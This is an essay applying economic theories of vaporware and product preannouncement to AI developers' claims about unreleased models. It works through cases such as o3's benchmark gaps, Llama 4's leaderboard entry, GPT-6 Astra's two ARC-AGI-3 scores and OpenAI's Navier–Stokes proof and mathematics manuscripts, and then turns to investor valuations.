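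Whether a firm lies depends on what buyers already believe. If buyers think an upgrade at date 3 is more likely than not, and that a firm that misses date 3 still has a fair chance of delivering at date 4, all three kinds of firm promise date 3. When nothing arrives, the slowest firm admits that its upgrade will come at date 5, because it has already won enough customers and the doubts created by a second lie would hurt it more than the lie would help. But if buyers would assume the worst after a missed date, the middling firm is honest from the start, though the slowest one still lies.

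Levy describes lying by a trusted firm as cashing in a reputation. Firms gain the most from lying when people trust them, and their announcements are more honest when the public is cynical. A well-regarded AI developer that will soon need money would be a natural candidate for this kind of lie.

In a theory by Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao (2001), a firm announces a false release date to discourage rivals from developing competing products. The firm loses something by lying, but for some firms the benefit outweighs the loss. Choi and colleagues object that Bayus, Jain and Rao assumed this loss without explaining where it comes from.

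Bayus, Jain and Rao also found that 47% of 123 software products that firms had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. The figure doesn't show how many of those firms lied and how many were too optimistic. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84% overran their schedule or budget or lacked some planned features, and sponsors cancelled more than 30% before completion. Plenty of software would therefore have been late even if managers had honestly expected to finish on time.

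*Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) models an established firm that may or may not have a new version of its product, and a rival deciding whether to enter the market. The rival will lose money by entering if the new version exists. Haan found that firms without a new version behave exactly like firms with one, so the rival learns nothing about whether it exists.

The proof in Haan's *Supplemental Materials* depends on how much of its current product the firm sells, which buyers and the rival can both see. If everyone knew the truth, a firm with a new version would sell to half of all potential buyers, and a firm without one would sell to five-elevenths. In the equilibrium that Haan considers most plausible, the firm without one also sells to half. Buyers and the rival then can't tell from sales whether a new version exists, but the bluff can still keep the rival out.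 If entering the market costs half of what a successful entrant would earn, the rival stays out whenever it thinks a new version is more likely than not.

Bluffing hurts buyers in the short run, according to Haan, but it may benefit them later. A firm can still bluff if its research fails, so research is less risky and the firm is willing to spend more on it.

Choi and colleagues give a reason why a firm might tell the truth. Buyers can take an existing product now or wait for a new one, and they can't switch after buying. The new product will be good or bad. The firm knows which, and it also knows how likely it is to produce good products in general, which buyers can only guess. If the firm sells just one product, it gains whenever buyers wait, so it always claims the product is good and buyers ignore the claim.

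A firm that plans to sell a second product has a reason not to lie about the first. If it lies, buyers will stop trusting it and won't wait for the next one. Firms with the best research have the most to lose, because their next product is likely to be good. They stay silent when a product disappoints, while weaker firms lie. Buyers can't tell a true claim from a false one when it is made, but a claim is still some evidence of a good product, because some firms with bad products don't make one.

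In this theory, an admission can even raise a firm's standing, because only a firm with good prospects can risk making one. Anthropic's footnote playing down Mythos 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is what we would expect from a firm with a reputation to protect. But Anthropic had recently filed for a stock-market listing, so its lawyers may have insisted on the footnote.

The result does not depend on network effects. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) leaves them out, allows for a continuous range of firms and again finds a cut-off above which firms are honest and below which they are willing to lie.

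Stephen Morris (2001) showed that concern for reputation can also lead a well-meaning adviser to withhold true information that would make them look biased. A developer that has found something alarming in an unreleased model might likewise keep quiet if it expects readers to treat the warning as an advertisement.

### Firms that prefer silence

Firms also have reasons to say nothing. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, Ofek and Turut (2013) considered an established firm and a possible rival, both unsure whether anyone will want a new kind of product. If the established firm announces plans to develop it, the rival may decide it is too late to compete. But the rival may also conclude from the announcement that the market must be promising, while silence makes the market look worse.

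The better choice depends on how well the established firm can forecast demand and how much an early announcement would increase demand. A poor forecaster reveals little about the market by announcing plans, so when the boost to demand is small, it announces plans it may not intend to carry out. A good forecaster in the same situation stays silent and surprises everyone, which Ofek and Turut call "suddenware". If the boost is large, the good forecaster announces its plans truthfully, even though nobody would punish it for lying.

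*Innovation Preannouncement and Entry in a Vertically Differentiated Industry* describes a trade-off for newcomers. Announcing early stops buyers from committing to the established product, but it also warns the established firm, which can act first. Heiko Gerlach (2004) found that the threat of a pre-emptive price cut could be enough to stop the newcomer from announcing.

When a company announces its plans, its rival can benefit too. In *Vaporware in a quality differentiation model with preannouncement*, Li and Van Cayseele argue that two similar computer makers can use announcements to settle which of them will aim for higher quality. Both then earn more than they would by choosing the same quality and competing for the same customers.

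### Why do these theories disagree?

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens after a firm lies. In Haan's theory, the firm and its rival meet only once, so a firm with nothing to sell loses nothing by claiming to have a product. In Choi and colleagues' model, claims are also uninformative when the firm has only one product, but they become informative when it has a second. Bayus, Jain and Rao assume that lying carries a penalty. These results are compatible because they describe different situations.

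The honest firm in Ofek and Turut's model tells the truth even though it faces no penalty for lying. An announcement attracts customers but may also attract a rival, so a firm that doesn't intend to develop the product has less reason to announce it. An AI developer faces the same trade-off when it announces a result that competitors didn't know was possible.

The economists also disagree about who gets hurt. Franklin Fisher and colleagues, defending IBM's early announcements in 1983, argued that firms were very unlikely to lie deliberately because doing so would ruin their reputations. Choi and colleagues found that some firms lie anyway, but buyers still gain on average because they know this and discount what they hear. In Farrell and Saloner's theory, nobody lies, yet some people are worse off because the new product can arrive unexpectedly after they have bought the old one.

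The optimistic result depends heavily on buyers knowing how often firms lie and adjusting their beliefs by the right amount. The readers who shared a film credited to a version of Fable that Anthropic had never announced were not doing this.

Evidence from ordinary products gives some support to the emphasis on reputation. AMA's *Scholarly Insights* (2017), a digest of marketing research, reported that the stock market's first reaction to a preannouncement helps predict how the product will do only when the announcement is detailed and truthful, the firm backs it with advertising, and the brand has a strong reputation. It also helps if the product is a modest improvement in a market with little competition. OpenAI and Anthropic can supply the detail and the reputation, but they describe their new models as large advances and compete fiercely, so investors' first reactions to their claims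 may be less reliable.

### How much should a claim change a reader's mind?

A small example with invented numbers shows how Choi and colleagues' argument works. A developer has just trained a model that turned out weak. If it claims the model is strong, it gains 2 units, but outsiders later find out and stop believing its claims. The developer then loses 5 units in the next round if its next model is strong, and nothing if that model is weak too. A gain in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same gain now (a discount factor of 0.9).

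Let *p* be the chance that the developer's next model is strong. Honesty pays when

*p* × 0.9 × 5 > 2, which means *p* > 2 / (0.9 × 5) ≈ 0.44.

Suppose there are 100 developers. Half have a 60% chance of producing a strong model in any round, so they report honestly. The other half have a 30% chance, so they claim a strong model every time.

| | Developers | Strong models | Claims | False claims |
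|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance, honest | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 30% chance, always claim | 50 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 80 | 35 |

Before any announcement, the chance that a given developer has a strong model is 45%. Of the 80 developers that claim to have one, 45 are telling the truth, so a claim raises the chance slightly, to 45/80, or about 56%. Silence is much more informative in this example, because all 20 developers that make no claim have weak models.

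Suppose an outside body then tests every model, and the test catches 80% of false claims and never rejects a true one. It removes 28 of the 35 false claims. Of the 52 claims that remain, 45 are true, so the reader's belief goes up to about 87%. In this example, the test raises the reader's belief far more than the claim did.

A test could work even better if developers expect it. A weak developer would have only a 20% chance of getting away with a false claim, so lying would bring it 0.4 on average instead of 2. It would still lose its credibility in the end. For a developer with a 30% chance of a strong next model, that means an average loss of 0.3 × 0.9 × 5, or 1.35. Because this is more than the 0.4 it would gain, it would stop lying, and every claim would be true.

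An AI developer can usually decline a third-party evaluation. A refusal may be a sign that the model is weak, but a developer may also refuse because it wants to protect trade secrets or is short of time. A refusal is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if every developer with a strong model agreed to tests.

The 56% is sensitive to the numbers chosen. If the developer cares only half as much about the next round as about this one, perhaps because it needs money soon, the cut-off rises to 0.8. Then every developer with a weak model lies, so all 100 developers make the same claim and the reader's belief stays at 45%, as in Haan's result.

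In Choi and colleagues' theory, a trusted firm gains in the next round even if its next product is bad, because buyers wait for it anyway. If that gain is also 2, the cut-off falls to about 0.07, and even the weaker developers do better by telling the truth. To judge a real developer's claims, a reader would need to know roughly what it stands to lose. Only developers' records can show how often their claims have turned out to be wrong.

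### The Osborne effect

An announcement can also damage the firm that makes it, because customers who hear that something better is coming may stop buying what is on sale. This is called the Osborne effect, after the Osborne Computer Corporation, which began selling an early portable computer, the Osborne 1, in 1981. In early 1983 its founder, Adam Osborne, showed journalists the next machine, the Executive. When dealers heard about it, they cancelled their orders for the Osborne 1. The company went bankrupt that September.

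The story is probably too simple. Mike McCarthy, a former employee, later told the columnist Robert X. Cringely that Kaypro was already taking sales with a machine that had a larger screen and cost $400 less than the Executive. Osborne also spent about $2 million turning $150,000 worth of leftover parts into computers. The early announcement may have hurt the company, but a better-run firm might have survived it.

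The effect makes sense in theory, even if Osborne is a doubtful example. It is built into Haan's calculations, where buyers who are certain that nothing new is coming will pay 50% more for the current product than buyers who are certain of a replacement, as long as no rival enters.

Rao and Turut (2019), in *New Product Preannouncement*, add a psychological reason. They use the term "phantom" for an announced product that nobody can buy yet. Experiments have shown that people compare the available options with a phantom even when they don't intend to wait for it, which makes the current product look worse. Rao and Turut found that a firm with a lower-quality product can therefore lose more today by announcing than it will gain later, in which case it should not announce.

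In *Vaporware*, Bao (2008) weighs the sales a firm loses by announcing a product early against the sales it takes from competitors. A firm with a large market share mostly holds back its own sales, so misleading announcements are profitable only for a firm with a small share and a much better product on the way. This contradicts the usual view that dominant firms are the main users of vaporware.

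AI developers have less to fear from the Osborne effect than computer makers did. Someone who bought an Osborne 1 in 1983 was stuck with it, but a ChatGPT subscriber pays by the month and an API customer pays by the token. Neither has to choose between using today's model and waiting for the next. For the same reason, a developer can't hurt a rival's sales much by persuading customers to wait. Long contracts with large companies are an exception, since an announcement just before a customer signs one could matter.

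An announced but unreleased AI model may still affect how people see one they can use. For instance, customers who had read about OpenAI's gold-medal Olympiad model may have been disappointed that GPT-5 was a different model. According to Rao and Turut's theory, this disappointment would matter more for a developer whose current model was already behind its rivals.

### Where the comparison with software fails

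All these theories of preannouncement are about products that firms intend to sell, or want people to think they will sell. In Choi and colleagues' theory, a firm gains from a claim only by profiting from sales to buyers who waited. In Haan's, a rival stays out of the market only because it expects to have to compete with the new product. An AI developer may gain from a model it never sells if the claim impresses investors or recruits, and it can also use the model itself. We can't use these theories to estimate those gains.

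Not selling a model also removes the main check on the developer's honesty. Choi and colleagues assume that buyers learn the truth when the product comes out. If it never comes out, they may never learn the truth, and the developer can keep its reputation as well as the gain from lying. In the worked example, developers with a 60% chance of a strong next model were honest because they expected to be found out. They would start lying if the chance of discovery fell below about 74%, since 0.74 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 5 is roughly 2.

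Other things being equal, a claim about a model due for release is more credible than one about a model that will stay inside the company. Proofs and third-party evaluations matter most for internal models, since customers will never be able to test them.

Claims about a trained AI model are easier to check, in one respect, than a software firm's promise of a new version next spring. The promise was a forecast, and nobody could test a program that didn't exist. Scores for a trained model are already true or false, and the developer could let outsiders check them on the day it publishes them. A false score is also harder to excuse than a missed release date, which could have many innocent causes.

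Developers also make claims far more often than IBM announced computers. Each release lets customers compare the product with what the developer said about it, which helps them judge claims about models they can't use. Anthropic's customers, for example, could use Fable 5 to get some idea of whether the April claims about Mythos Preview had been reasonable. Customers never got to test OpenAI's Olympiad model this way, but people who had used OpenAI's other models had some basis for believing the company. A developer that stopped releasing models would slowly lose this source of trust and have to rely more on outside tests or on results that people can check themselves.

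## How well have such claims held up?

Most of the famous scores were genuine, in that some model achieved them under some conditions. But customers often got a different model, or the same one running with much less computing power. Outright false claims seem to be rarer. Outsiders caught the best-known ones within days, though an unknown number may have gone undetected.

### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the o3 it sold

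OpenAI advertised o3 in December 2024 with its scores on two difficult benchmarks. When outsiders tested the released model on both in April 2025, it scored much lower.

One benchmark was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize foundation. The foundation tested the o3 model announced in December on puzzles it keeps hidden. That model solved 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing. The released o3 solved 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

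ARC Prize used the same hidden puzzles both times, so the choice of puzzles can't explain this gap. Differences in computing power explain some of it. The December model gained about 12 points from the 172-fold increase in computing power, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model used less than the December one at every setting. But OpenAI had also retuned the model for its products. Even the December run that used less computing power beat the released model's medium setting by 23 points, and nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the December model to find out how much of that difference came from the retuning.

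The other benchmark was FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI claimed just over 25% in December, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model, on a set that had grown from 180 problems to 290. If the larger set included all the old problems, the new ones can't explain the whole drop, because a model that solved a quarter of the old problems and none of the new ones would still have scored about 16%. A difference in computing power probably explains most of the drop, since OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's later result.

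FrontierMath was also less independent than it looked. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI had paid for its creation, the two organisations had agreed to keep this quiet until the o3 announcement, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise, but readers had to trust that it hadn't, and an outside benchmark is supposed to remove the need for that trust.

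### A video and a leaderboard entry

In December 2023 Google published a video in which Gemini appeared to watch a person drawing and playing games, and to answer aloud without delay. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts. In one scene Gemini seemed to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a hand moving in front of the camera, but the model had received pictures of all three hand shapes together, with a hint that this was a game.

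Google had noted under the video that it had cut delays and shortened the answers. It also published the real prompts in a blog post, which let outsiders compare them with the video. The model could do roughly what the video showed, but not in a live conversation.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download and advertised second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. But Meta had entered an unreleased "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

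*The Benchmark Trap* recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The votes accurately recorded what people thought of the answers they saw. Meta misled readers by presenting the result alongside a product that had not achieved it, and outsiders found this out quickly only because they had the product.

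### Why did GPT-6 Astra get two scores on the same day?

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking video games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A model scores higher for finishing levels in fewer actions, relative to a human baseline, so the score is not just the share of games solved.

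The difference came from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises a conversation when it outgrows the model's memory, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had worked out in July why this matters, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning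 and summarized long histories instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize ran Astra on games that are not public, at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. Costs in the table are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
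|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum, as long as its memory was intact. Without that memory, it needed a lot of reasoning to reach even 62.7%, and the runs cost more.

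Both scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI uses those features in ChatGPT and Codex, so the 99.9% score probably better reflects what a customer would get. But it doesn't reliably show Astra's lead over other models unless they were also tested with their own developers' features.

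Readers were soon making that comparison anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* described how news coverage, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an enormous improvement, and OpenAI had little need for the larger one. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but did not call it artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that most real work lacks.

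Differences in test harnesses and settings can also produce large gaps when nobody is trying to flatter a model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report on an open model, collected published scores for other open models. On one conversation benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 in a report by NVIDIA and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. NVIDIA was using the model as a comparison for its own work, so it had no obvious reason to inflate the score. A 13-point gap between a developer's preview and a later outside test therefore does not by itself suggest dishonesty.

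### How developers choose which scores to show

A developer can give a misleading picture with accurate scores by publishing only the benchmarks on which its model does well. If two equally good models are run on the same 20 benchmarks, chance alone might put each ahead on about ten, and either developer could publish only the ten that favor its model.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied what developers choose to publish. They took 139 model releases from 2025 by seven Western and four Chinese developers, and recorded by hand the 231 benchmarks in the main announcements. They then classified each benchmark by what its creators said it measured, to compare this with how developers described it.

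Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 American mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Readers comparing two new models will often find few tests that both developers reported.

Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases.

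Criticism of a benchmark made little visible difference to how often it was mentioned. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that test came afterwards. Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and over half of those benchmarks dated from 2025.

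Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their evidence better supports the claim about measurement than the implied claim about developers' motives. They did not rerun any tests or see which scores developers had left out, and a new benchmark may appear only once because the old ones had become too easy. They also excluded system cards, where developers publish many more results. Still, the models they studied were being released, so outsiders could soon run the missing tests. If a model stays inside the company, outsiders may only ever see the results the developer selects.

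### Can a developer prove a claim without releasing the model?

A third-party evaluation is most useful when the tester chooses the questions, runs the model itself and decides what to publish. ARC Prize's test of o3 in December 2024 came close to this, and its figures were right, but the version it tested never went on sale. An evaluator can confirm what one version did on one set of tasks, but the developer can change the model afterwards. The number of runs also matters. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated attack, which is too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

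Official grading of a competition establishes that the answers are correct. Google DeepMind matched OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI arranged its own marking. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* noted that companies were testing models still in development, on an approximation of the exam that students sat.

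Google's next release showed how little an official mark reveals about a product. Within two weeks, the company gave subscribers a faster version of its gold-medal system, which it said reached only bronze level on the same problems in its own tests. The coordinators had marked the original answers correctly, but customers couldn't tell from those marks how much of that ability Google would be able to sell at a reasonable speed.

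A partner with limited access that uses a model for weeks sees how often it fails in everyday work, how much supervision it needs and what each job costs. A contest result shows none of this. But a partner that wants to keep its access has a reason to hold back criticism, and its contract may limit what it can publish. A partner that tries the model on only one kind of work also can't say much about how it handles other kinds.

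A mathematical proof is unusual because anyone can inspect it, including people the developer would not have chosen as testers. Developers have still made false claims about mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

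OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when an unreleased model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points on a plane. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI first sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a companion paper.

Outsiders could check formal proofs in Lean for the ten results that OpenAI published in August to advertise Astra, but they could not check what the results had cost. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. He also read the advertised $2,000 as the cost of each result, whereas MacRumors had reported it as the cost of all ten.

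### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters on a press call that an unreleased model had found such a breakdown. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not then published the proof. OpenAI soon released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated 8 September, with a paper and a formal version in Lean. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite.

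GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified the formal version in 17 hours. Readers can rerun the Lean check themselves instead of trusting Astra, but they still have to trust that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If the file defined a "smooth" flow slightly wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Mathematicians have to read the definitions to rule this out, which is much less work than checking the whole argument.

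Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct, and Quanta Magazine reported that it had given mathematicians confidence, subject to further scrutiny. But Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper, "certainly not on the human side".

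In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem has four versions, and the one OpenAI says it proved, statement C, explicitly allows such a force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under such a force would satisfy the Clay Institute, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company had doubts too. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it, though many readers of the headlines may have assumed it does.

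The decision about the prize is weak evidence either way. The institute's rules require publication and then a two-year wait for mathematicians to accept a solution, so OpenAI couldn't have collected the money soon. *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, in International Business Times, reported that the institute had not accepted the proof that September, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

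Readers of the proof also can't tell what it cost to produce. OpenAI says a group of around 10,000 agents found the solution in about 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens on this problem and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians in a dispute with the company over credit put it at about $15 million. At $50 per million output tokens, apparently the price of GPT-6 Astra at the time, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million and 300 billion would cost $15 million. Both estimates could be about right if the mathematicians' figure covers all the problems. But only OpenAI knows what its internal model costs to run, which may be much more or less than Astra.

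A reader also can't tell from the proof how much people helped. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers showed that solution to the other groups and moved agents over from the remaining Millennium problems. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, and they switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The proof is no less impressive as mathematics, but "a model solved it in 88 hours" leaves out the researchers who were deciding where to look, and outsiders know about their role only because OpenAI described it.

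### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI also said in September that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not name them. Mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results, which gave outsiders a way to test the claim.

This time OpenAI disclosed more about how it got the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. On average, each result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The method therefore appears to need far less computing than the Navier–Stokes effort, although the average excludes failures.

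Readers can't calculate the model's success rate by dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%), because one family can cover several problems, and OpenAI may have left out correct answers that it found uninteresting or published wrong ones. But they can at least see from the 4,000 figure that there were a great many attempts behind the published papers. They had no such information about the ten results in August.

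Many, but not all, of the manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cited the website Retraction Watch. The three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.

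Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but that was after one day, when nobody could have read most of the papers. The remaining errors are most likely in the papers without formal proofs, which also take the longest to check.

People were more involved in some results than in others. Most came from one fixed procedure, but the exceptions included a proof in algebraic geometry and the most celebrated result, on the Riemann zeta function. People edited the write-up of the zeta function result to make it readable.

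Mathematicians were impressed and annoyed, sometimes by the same papers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the zeta result would get an "instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems told Information Age that the paper on it was unintelligible, and that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse them.

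Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, has warned that proofs may arrive faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder. That would weaken proofs as public evidence, at least for results that no computer has checked. A developer could publish hundreds of papers and receive months of press coverage before anyone had read the weaker ones.

Even if every remaining paper turns out to be correct, a mathematician thinking of paying for the model still wouldn't know how often its apparent proofs are right, because OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish. To find out, someone outside the company would have to pick the problems, run the model and count both the right and wrong answers.

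## Do investors pay for models that are not on sale?

Investors have put billions of dollars into AI developers that had nothing to sell, so they are willing to pay for models that don't exist yet. It is much harder to show that announcing a particular unreleased model brings a developer extra money. Someone who buys a share in OpenAI or Anthropic gets a claim on the revenue from models already on sale and a chance at larger revenue from later ones. An unreleased model earns little or nothing, but it is evidence of how likely that larger revenue is.

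In the simplest terms,

value of the company = value of its present business + *p* × value of a strong next model,

where *p* is the investor's estimate of the chance that the next model is strong. Suppose a strong model would add $100 billion. In the earlier worked example about false claims, a bare claim raised a reader's belief from 45% to about 56%, and a claim that had survived an outside test raised it to about 87%. An investor with those beliefs would value the company about $11 billion higher after the claim alone and about $42 billion higher after the test. The numbers are invented, but when this much money is at stake, even a claim that barely changes anyone's mind can be worth a lot.

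The $100 billion figure is based on the developer selling the model. If it won't, investors have to believe that the model will cut the company's costs or help it build something else to sell. A developer can therefore attract investors with a model it never releases, but probably only if they expect it to release another one.

### What investors see in private

Large investors can ask a private company for its accounts, and sometimes for a look at what it is building, so they don't have to rely on press releases.

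OpenAI gave Microsoft early access to GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, months before releasing the model in March 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later told Wired that he had tested it by having it translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. This is a well-documented case of an investor trying an unreleased model before paying, but ChatGPT's success two months earlier would have made OpenAI attractive anyway. Microsoft also planned to put GPT-4 into its own products, so it was paying for a model that it expected to sell.

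A private demonstration lets a developer impress an investor without alerting rivals, and the investor can choose the tasks. If the largest investors have already seen a demonstration, they learn little from a public announcement. The announcement may still raise the price they pay, because they care what the next buyer will offer, and that buyer may know only what was in the news. Public claims should matter more once anyone can buy the shares.

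Private demonstrations leave few records, so outsiders can't compare deals in which investors saw an unreleased model with deals in which they didn't. That comparison would come closest to showing whether investors pay for models that are not on sale.

### Companies funded without a product

Safe Superintelligence is the most extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In September 2024 Reuters reported that the company, which had about ten employees, had raised $1 billion, at a valuation that unnamed sources put at $5 billion. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

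Between those two deals, Safe Superintelligence published no model, benchmark score or demonstration. Investors may have seen something in private, but the sixfold rise in its valuation can't have come from a public capability claim. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. At the end of 2025 the company still had no product, though Sutskever had begun to say it might release something sooner than he had planned.

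Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in July 2025, five months after Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced the company. One investor told The Information that the pitch was absurd, and that Murati said she had the best people in AI but couldn't answer questions. In October 2025 the company released Tinker, a tool for customising other developers' open models. But co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that month, and two more founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026. Within about six months of the funding round, investors had lost an important part of the team they had paid for.

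AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would begin with fundamental research and that nobody should expect a product within months.

These investors were paying mainly for the founders, whose reputations came largely from work at companies that had released models. The deals show that a developer can raise money without revenue, but not that announcing an unreleased model helps, since none of the three developers had one to announce. News coverage also favors successes, because researchers who ask for a billion dollars and are turned down rarely tell reporters.

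The sums investors put into companies with no model on sale are small compared with what the largest developers need. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would cover about 0.3% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in long-term commitments. Investors' money can support a company of a few dozen researchers for years, but a company with commitments as large as Anthropic's also needs revenue from customers.

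### Valuation and revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

If investors were paying more and more for models that customers couldn't use, valuations should have risen faster than revenue. The table compares valuations with run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. No auditor has checked these run rates, and for most of the period the only figures available to outsiders came from the companies or unnamed sources.

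| Developer | Date of valuation | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate | Origin of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oct 2024 | $157 billion | $3.6 billion | 44 | Documents seen by the New York Times |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025 | $500 billion | $20 billion, forecast for December | 25 | OpenAI's chief executive |
| OpenAI | Mar 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 | OpenAI |
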